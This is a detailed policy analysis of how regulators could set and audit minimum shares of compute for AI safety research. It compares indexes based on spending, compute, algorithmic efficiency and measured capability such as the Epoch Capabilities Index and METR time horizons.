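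A single week is also a small sample. A large training run that week would lower the safety share, and a burst of testing before a release would raise it. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, when no legal duty depended on the answer. Under a binding floor, it would have a reason to classify borderline work as safety.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much of their work the public might see. In that study, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. A compute share is a single number and should be easier to publish, but Anthropic might still redact the list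 of projects behind it.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed binding minimum shares of compute in *How to pace the US frontier*, a paper mainly about slowing AI progress. One of its options would require developers to use at least 70% of their total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the proposal took about a week's work.

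The customer minimum takes chips away from research while letting developers keep earning money. Developers would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI elsewhere, since they could otherwise continue their research by labeling it customer service.

The group tries to design the safety minimum so that a regulator doesn't have to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably mix the two. Developers would have to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A developer that used its safety compute to make models more capable would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would check that the work had been published and could approve redactions.

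Publication has two drawbacks. A developer may keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would then be about systems unlike the ones it uses. Publication also removes only the developer's private gain from capability research. If useful capability research is published anyway, every competitor gets it, which could increase the overall risk. The AI Futures Project recognises this trade-off and would start with a minimum of about 5%, which it considers low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went to capability research. It would raise the minimum to around 25% once the arrangement worked.

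Even the starting level would be slightly above the rough 4% of total compute that Anthropic's figures imply, and 25% would be about six times as high. Developers might lose less progress than these numbers suggest, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Suppose a developer uses 62% of its compute for capability research and 4% for safety, and its compute grows fourfold every year. Raising the safety share to 25% would cut capability research to 41%. Growth would restore the lost amount in:

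ln(62/41) / ln(4) ≈ 0.3 years

That is less than four months. Adding the 70% customer minimum would cut capability research to 5%, and it would then take about 22 months to recover. The calculation assumes that progress depends only on compute and that growth continues at the same rate, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference between a safety floor and a deliberate slowdown.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about constant shares. It expects them to gain time mostly while AI is still relatively weak, but would rather gain it later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research. It therefore wants the government to measure capability and adjust the minimums. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof likewise would rather vary limits on research compute over time than impose a complete pause.

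In principle, the group would rather limit each developer's estimated risk, but it thinks compute shares are harder for a hostile government to abuse. An assessor could exaggerate the risk from a company the government disliked, and nobody could prove the bias. A fixed percentage of compute is the same for every developer, and cheating on it is easier to prove.

### Auditing the shares

Any of these minimums would need an audit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) gives a detailed design for one. Like the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen mainly want to verify a slowdown, but a regulator could use the same records to enforce a safety minimum.

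The developer keeps a log of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The entry for a research job also covers its code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. When a customer uses a model, the log shows which model answered, how many tokens it processed and whether the developer later trained on the results. It also includes the conversation, unless the developer has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

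The developer then converts the hours into a single unit, such as H100 equivalents, and the conversion ratios can change the result. Suppose a developer has a thousand old chips and a thousand new ones, and does all its safety work on the old ones. The safety share is a third if a new chip counts as two old ones, but a quarter if it counts as three. There may be no single correct ratio, because a new chip can be much better at one kind of work and only a little better at another. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish the ratios they use.

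Next, people and AI systems sort the work into capability research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which counted work as capability research when it served both aims equally. A project mostly about safety that also made a model somewhat more useful would presumably count as safety for Anthropic and as capability for Dean and Larsen, so Anthropic's 6% might be lower under their rule. They admit that many cases are hard to classify.

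The developer also estimates how much of its compute was idle because of equipment failures, spare machines or new equipment not yet in use, which completes the account of all its compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, a developer under no restrictions uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 2% for customer requests that it later trains on. Other customer requests take 19%, systems that monitor for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. About 6% of research compute in this example therefore goes to work that doesn't advance capabilities, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls to 20% of compute and customers get 51%.

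The developer would publish its breakdown perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classified as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used by projects outside the capability category was really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the true figure was 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but close to 100% over a year of reports. Someone reading the description would still have to recognise the project as capability research.

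Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or place them under a law with serious penalties. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check their figures carefully. Finally, an independent auditor would verify each report.

Dean and Larsen think this basic procedure would be too unreliable for a slowdown, because developers would be under great pressure to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. The figure comes from their reasoning about what stricter audits could achieve, not from a trial at a working laboratory.

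The usefulness of that accuracy depends on whether the 6% refers to total compute or to each category. If it means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily tell a developer using 20% for capability research from one using 66%. But a developer reporting 5% for safety might be using none, and one reporting 25% might be using 19%. The audit could therefore verify a drastic slowdown but not the 5% minimum with which the AI Futures Project would begin, and enforcement would depend mostly on the publication requirement. If the error is instead 6% of each category, a reported 25% would be accurate to within 1.5 points, which is good enough for almost any floor.

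Dean and Larsen are particularly concerned about misclassified work and about computing that takes place outside the company. They note that both can distort the figures without anyone deliberately lying, since staff who know which number matters may settle doubtful cases in the company's favour. Auditors can examine misclassified work because it is in the log, but outside work may never be recorded there, and ample computing power is available for it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents and tentatively estimates that the leading developers use less than half of it. But a developer normally has to pay for outside computing, so an auditor who can also see its accounts may find the payments there.

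## How efficiency gains separate inputs from capability

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less money and compute. A safety floor tied to those inputs could therefore shrink while the risk stayed the same, even if an auditor could verify every dollar and chip-hour.

Suppose a developer spends $9 billion on a research programme and must spend 5% of that, or $450 million, on safety work. If the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, a second developer can match the result for $3 billion after one year or $1 billion after two. At $1 billion, it would owe only $50 million in safety work for an equally capable model. It would owe less because it really did spend less, not because it gamed the rule. To keep the requirement at $450 million, the regulator would have to raise the rate to 45% after two years and 135% after three, when the required safety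 spending would exceed the cost of the whole programme.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Better training methods reduce the computing a developer needs to get the same result. Between 2012 and 2019, they cut the compute required to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, by 97.7%, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that in older fields such as chess and Go, gains from better algorithms were only about 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress in language models may be better training data.

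Chips also get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades. If that continued, and better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the cost of that capability would fall 4.5-fold a year. The $450 million floor would then be $22 million after two years. A floor set as a share of compute would avoid the extra fall caused by cheaper chips. But cheaper chips do less harm than these figures suggest, because safety researchers use chips too. The $22 million would buy as much computing as $50 million did two years earlier, though it would pay for far fewer researchers.

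Distillation from a larger teacher model can save much more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only about 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. If a developer distils its own model, the teacher's training was part of its research compute at some point. A developer that distils a competitor's model may never use any compute to train a teacher. With savings like DistilBERT's, its training compute would be about 3% of the competitor's, and a floor set in proportion to training compute would also be about 3% of the competitor's.

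The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also weakens the link between compute and capability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation in force or in draft assumed that larger pretraining runs drive capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released later that year, supports this warning. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it improved on GPT-4.5 by about as much as the frontier usually advances in a year. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which performed about as well.

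Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. That reason no longer holds for developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning. They also doubted that later training could make up for a pretraining run many times smaller. GPT-5 isn't clear evidence against this, since a factor of five is small for AI training.

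Having a model reason longer at the time of use can shift costs from research to serving customers. Suppose one developer spends $1 billion on research. Another reaches the same capability with $200 million of research by letting its model think longer, which adds $800 million a year to the cost of serving customers. If the safety obligation is 5% of research spending, the first developer owes $50 million and the second owes $10 million. An index based on total compute would treat them much more alike.

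The causes therefore affect each index differently:

| Change, with capability held constant | Research spending | Research compute | Compute of the final pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms or data | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Cheaper chips | Falls | No change | No change |
| Distillation from a competitor's model | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Compute moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning | Little change | Little change | Falls |
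| Less training, more reasoning at the time of use | Falls | Falls | Falls |

### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published it in 2024 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

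L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

The other letters are constants. The researchers then treated each year's better methods as extra parameters and data. N becomes N × exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D becomes D × exp(b(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year and Y₀ is a base year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of exp(a + b) each year. A threefold fall means a + b is about 1.1.

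The earlier data ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining. With updated data, Epoch AI reports that the 95% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. In the same post, Epoch AI concedes that it was wrong to model every laboratory as having equally good methods, and that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, by the method behind the ECI, and related it to training compute, F:

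C = k ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models separates the two, because models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so any difference in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods raised capability as much as using about six times the compute would (exp(0.297/0.168)).

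Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Two of the families implied fourfold and fivefold gains a year, and the third implied a twentyfold gain. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from 1, at which a compute floor would not drift, to 50.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. It took a series of capability levels on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each level, it found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall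 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The lines range from a twofold fall a year at one capability level to a fall of about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on the full version of MIRI's post took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one capability level over the next year.

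MIRI's figures are higher partly because they describe catching up. Once somebody has built a model, others know that such a model is possible, may learn how it works and can train on its outputs. Developers at the frontier have to get more from a given amount of compute without a better model to learn from. In the $9 billion example, the frontier figure applies to the first developer and the catch-up figure to the second.

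Newer work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated that improvements shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or a little over threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI guesses about tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli) still found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

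Running a model has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. When the paper counted only open-weight models, whose prices should be closer to cost, and removed the effect of cheaper chips, the decline was about threefold a year. This is similar to the 2024 estimate for training, but the two measure different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

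Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. This affects a safety floor because evaluators have to run the newest models. Suppose a floor pays for 1,000 full rounds of testing this year. If the floor doubles next year but the cost of a round triples, the floor will pay for only 667 rounds of the new model.

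### Effective compute

The obvious fix is to index the floor to effective compute, which adjusts for efficiency gains. If the official gain is threefold a year, 100 units of compute in the base year and 11 units two years later both count as about 100, so the floor stays where it was.

This works only if the official rate is right. The developer that matches the $9 billion programme two years later spends $1 billion and, assuming chip prices haven't changed, uses a ninth of the compute. The regulator multiplies the $1 billion by the square of the official yearly gain and sets the floor at 5% of the result. The middle column of the table shows the floor at each of the central estimates above.

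| Official yearly gain | Floor proportional to effective compute | Floor that rises by $100 million per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $355 million |
| 3x | $450 million | $450 million |
| 6x | $1.8 billion | $510 million |
| 10x | $5 billion | $555 million |
| 16x | $12.8 billion | $595 million |
| 60x | $180 billion | $710 million |

The proportional floor is useless. With a gain of sixfold a year or more, the developer would owe more than its entire programme cost, and the highest estimate gives a floor 400 times the one from the lowest. The right-hand column uses a gentler schedule, in which the floor starts at $450 million for the original programme and changes by $100 million whenever effective compute changes tenfold. Moving from the 3x estimate to the 60x estimate then changes the floor by a factor of only 1.6. A schedule like this also makes some sense because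 Ho and colleagues' capability score rises by a constant amount each time compute grows by a given factor.

Either way, holding the floor at $450 million would cost the second developer 45% of its programme. Heim and Koessler describe a similar dilemma for triggers. Lowering a compute threshold as methods improve keeps it at the same capability level, but brings in startups and academics who can't easily bear the cost. They add that thresholds may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society may get better at handling models of a given capability. Two years after the first model appears, for example, software companies may have used it to fix many of the flaws that the second model could exploit.

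An industry-wide rate will also be wrong for individual developers. Mertens and colleagues found that one company can train two models that differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they use compute. A developer with an exceptional secret method would get the same multiplier as everyone else, so its obligations would be too light for its capability. The efficiency gain may also depend on the size of the training run. In one experiment Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

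To estimate each developer's efficiency separately, a regulator could test that developer's models and work out how much compute a base-year developer would have needed to match them. The tests would already measure capability, so converting the result into compute would only add another source of error. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it, and just as easy to game. They call the metric promising but recommend against using it in regulation for now, and think it is better suited to internal use by companies, which have the data.

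### Who would set the official rate

Existing rules leave this kind of judgement to officials. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect changes such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may be a mistake, because cheaper chips let more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP but don't make a model trained with that much compute any more dangerous. They also mention an alternative, a threshold that automatically stays a factor of ten below the largest training run to date. This threshold would not require an estimate of efficiency, but it would rise as the largest developers grew and exempt developers that were catching up to them.

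If a safety floor used an official rate of algorithmic progress, that rate would attract more lobbying than a threshold, because every covered developer's bill would depend on it. The statistician's choices can change the rate substantially. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that easy performance targets make better algorithms look unimportant, since early methods can reach them with a bit more compute. With hard targets, better algorithms seem to account for almost all of the improvement. A developer's lawyers could therefore argue for an easier benchmark without disputing any measurements.

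Revising the official estimate of efficiency gains would also be disruptive. If the estimated annual gain went from threefold to sixfold after three years, a proportional floor would immediately become eight times as large. Under the gentler schedule, the floor would rise by about $90 million.

Developers have the best data on efficiency gains and an interest in a low estimate. Outsiders often don't know how much compute went into a model, particularly after pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessing in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. He presumably knows more than any outside statistician, but his company would pay more under a higher rate. Outside research isn't always independent either. Google DeepMind funded Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, and two of its five authors work there. A competitor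 would certainly raise these ties if a regulator adopted the study's sixfold estimate, though they don't make it wrong. A regulator could instead require developers to train small models with old and new methods and compare them under supervision, although gains at a small scale may not match those at a large one.

### Where the savings go

Defenders of input indexes can reply that when a given capability gets cheaper, frontier developers spend the same amount or more on a better model. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A floor indexed to such a developer's compute therefore rises quickly.

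Mertens and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, and the compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Away from the frontier, the smallest amount of compute that a major developer used to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

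Compute therefore tracked progress at the frontier well, but not most of what happened behind it. Even at the frontier, the study may overstate how well compute works as an index. Its data end before GPT-5, and it calculates compute from parameter and training token counts, which probably leaves out most reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have since improved without much growth in training compute. Developers seem to have put their savings into experiments, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead, which is another reason to prefer research compute to the compute of a single training run.

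Reinvestment does not raise what developers who catch up cheaply owe. Suppose the frontier developer in the first example increases its research spending 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which *From AGI to ASI* says investment in AI hardware has grown. After two years it spends $56 billion and owes $2.8 billion. The follower that has matched its old model for $1 billion owes $50 million. Two years later, another follower could do the same for $111 million and owe less than $6 million. If the original model could help someone build a biological weapon, the later ones could too, and by then there could be dozens of them.

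*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if efficiency keeps improving, compute thresholds will have to keep falling, and developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train such a model, regulating by compute would probably become infeasible.

Input indexes could also fail at the frontier if AI systems take over most AI research. Tadepalli models a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or human researchers. A safety floor tied to compute or payroll could then stay flat while models improved faster every month. Such an explosion requires AI systems to do a growing share of research tasks and get more research out of each chip, with both improving fast enough. This happened in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty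 about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the model's other inputs combined. The model leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. If that compute turns out to be a bottleneck, developers will have to keep buying chips to make progress, and a compute index will rise as they do.

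## Measured capability as the index

Spending and compute can both fall while a developer's models stay just as dangerous. A regulator could avoid this problem by testing the models and tying the safety floor to the results.

### The case for testing the model itself

Capability is closer to risk than any input. In Heim and Koessler's chain from training compute to risk, capability is one link away from risk, while training compute is three. A test result also doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the capability, so a model that cost $111 million should get the same score as an equally capable one that cost $9 billion, whether the savings came from better algorithms, cheaper chips or distillation.

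Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that, because of distillation and similar methods, a compute trigger can put models with identical capabilities under different rules. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that language. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update the definition regularly.

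How well a capability index covers cheap models depends on whether the floor is a fixed sum or a share of the developer's compute. If a certain score requires $450 million of safety work, a developer that spent $111 million on its model owes about four times that amount. If the score requires 25% of the developer's compute, a small developer owes the same share as a large one but a much smaller amount. That seems reasonable for monitoring customers, since a small developer probably has fewer of them. It is harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the possible harm doesn't shrink with the developer's budget.

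The main disadvantage of measured capability is timing. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so while a developer trains a much stronger model, its safety obligations would still be based on the previous one. Testing *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training, would shorten the delay.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long. Early models get almost nothing right on a hard test, and later models get almost everything right on an easy one. The ECI combines many tests of different difficulty, using a method that Ho and colleagues describe. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

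score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 95% at three units above, and 98% at four. The step from three units to four adds only three percentage points, so a few faulty questions can hide a large difference in capability between two strong models.

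Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlap in which benchmarks the models were tested on partly makes up for the missing scores. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 make it possible to compare benchmarks 1 and 3. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

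But many sets of values fit equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero, and they chose the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On their scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI's published index stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the index.

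The rankings broadly match people's experience of using the models. But a single number can't show that a model is unusually strong in one area. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A model with middling general ability and exceptional skill in virology would get a middling ECI, so a safety floor based on its ECI would be too low.

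### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that is easier to picture. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people 16 hours.

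The measure relies on longer tasks being harder for AI as well. METR's post on the research, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR fits a curve of this form:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

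A rule based on a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, would have to specify that rate. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles. If its odds are even on 16-hour tasks, they are two to one on 8-hour tasks and four to one, or 80%, on 4-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore 16 hours at a 50% success rate but 4 hours at 80%.

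The human times are themselves uncertain. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for forecasts of progress, but a safety floor would be tied to the horizons themselves, so errors in them would shift it.

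Doublings of the time horizon aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks lasting 2 minutes and tasks lasting 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

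Time horizons on benchmarks may also be a poor guide to messier work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes part of the gap to the benchmarks' use of tasks that a computer can grade automatically, which have clear right answers. Breaking into a network also has a fairly clear result, so the benchmarks may be a better guide to hacking than to research.

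The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. In their formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. But both measures depend on having tasks that the best models still fail. METR's capability update for late 2026, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

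Perplexity, the measure OpenAI has suggested, would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. As TheZvi notes in *AI #197*, OpenAI's figures are for its base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Under their own safety frameworks, developers look for particular abilities. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly defined these thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties specific precautions to particular capabilities.

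A developer starts with a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold by describing the help a model would have to give to make that harm much more likely. It then designs tests for that kind of help, which might be questions about laboratory problems, simulated computer networks to attack, or trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Finally, it decides whether the results together mean the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers those that could open new ones.

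These thresholds relate more directly to risk than the ECI does, since a test of hacking or virology doesn't depend on how well a model understands pronouns. But they make a coarse index, because a floor tied to OpenAI's levels could take only three values in each area of risk. OpenAI would also use its own judgement to decide which value applied.

Reasonable people can disagree about whether a capability threshold has been met. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI dramatically accelerating AI research. In November 2026, when the company was warning investors that it might soon meet this threshold, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that it appeared to have done so already, as quoted in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up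 the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The developer can also change the consequences. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI amended its framework in 2025 to say it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. A legal safety floor could use the same tests but would have to take both decisions away from the developer.

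### Why a score needs a schedule

A rule that demands 5% more safety work for every 5% rise in a developer's ECI has no fixed meaning, because the ECI has no true zero. The table shows the same improvement, 7.5 ECI points over GPT-5, on three scales that fit the benchmark results equally well.

| Scale | GPT-5 | The better model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ECI | 150 | 157.5 | 5% |
| Ho and colleagues' original scale | 2.65 | 2.97 | 12% |
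| ECI with 100 subtracted from every score | 50 | 57.5 | 15% |

The floor would rise by 5%, 12% or 15% for the same model. Temperature scales have the same problem. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number but not the heat, and in Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability can be guaranteed to have equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Five ECI points might be a small step at 150 and an enormous one at 200. If Lewis is right, a rule that adds one percentage point of compute for every five ECI points rests on an arbitrary scale.

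This doesn't rule out a capability index. A regulator can decide what to require at 170, 180 and 190 separately, by looking at what models with those scores can do. This only requires the scores to rank models in roughly the right order. The resulting schedule contains the regulator's judgement about risk, and the regulator has to defend it as a judgement.

The time horizon has a true zero, so proportions make more sense, but a share of compute that rose in proportion to the horizon would soon become impossible to meet. If a developer owed 5% of its compute at a horizon of 16 hours, it would owe 100% at 320 hours. That is 4.3 doublings away, or about a year and a half if horizons double every four months.

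Any schedule also has to specify an edition of the index. Epoch AI refits the formula as it adds new models and benchmarks, so the score of an unchanged model can change. If a law names a score of 205 but no edition, a refit could make the law stricter or looser without a legislative vote.

### A proposal for 25% of compute at 205 points

On November 19, 2026, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong proposed numbers for such a schedule. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach that score, and more as capabilities rise further. The short post had attracted one comment and almost no votes, but the proposal is still useful to test because ptd gives a reason for each number.

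The 25% is the midpoint of the low-end range ptd cites for nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 169. A doubling of METR's time horizon used to correspond to about 5 extra ECI points, so ptd assumes that 5 points also double the danger, and admits that this is heavily simplified.

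Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings. At 5 points each, AI would reach the same level of danger at an ECI of between 203 and 208. For the proposed 205, the increase over Astra is 36 points:

2^(36/5) ≈ 147

Under the proposal's assumption, a model scoring 205 would be about 147 times as dangerous as Astra. At 15 points a year, roughly the pace since 2024, the frontier would reach that score in 2.4 years.

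It could arrive much sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole frontier moved at those speeds, the 36 points would take 10 to 22 months.

The assumption about doubling matters most. Changing it moves the threshold a long way, if the target remains 147 times the danger of Astra:

| ECI points that double the danger | Score at 147 times Astra's danger | Years away at 15 points a year |
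|---|---|---|
| 3 | 191 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 205 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 241 | 4.8 |

There is little reason to prefer the middle row, because nothing connects a doubling in the length of software tasks to a doubling in expected harm. Danger could rise faster, because many attacks succeed only if every step does. An attack with 20 steps succeeds 12% of the time if the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and 82% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees something similar in AI research, where a moderate rise in ECI recently produced a large rise in useful research labour. Danger could also rise more slowly, because software companies can use the same models to fix flaws in their products before anyone exploits them.

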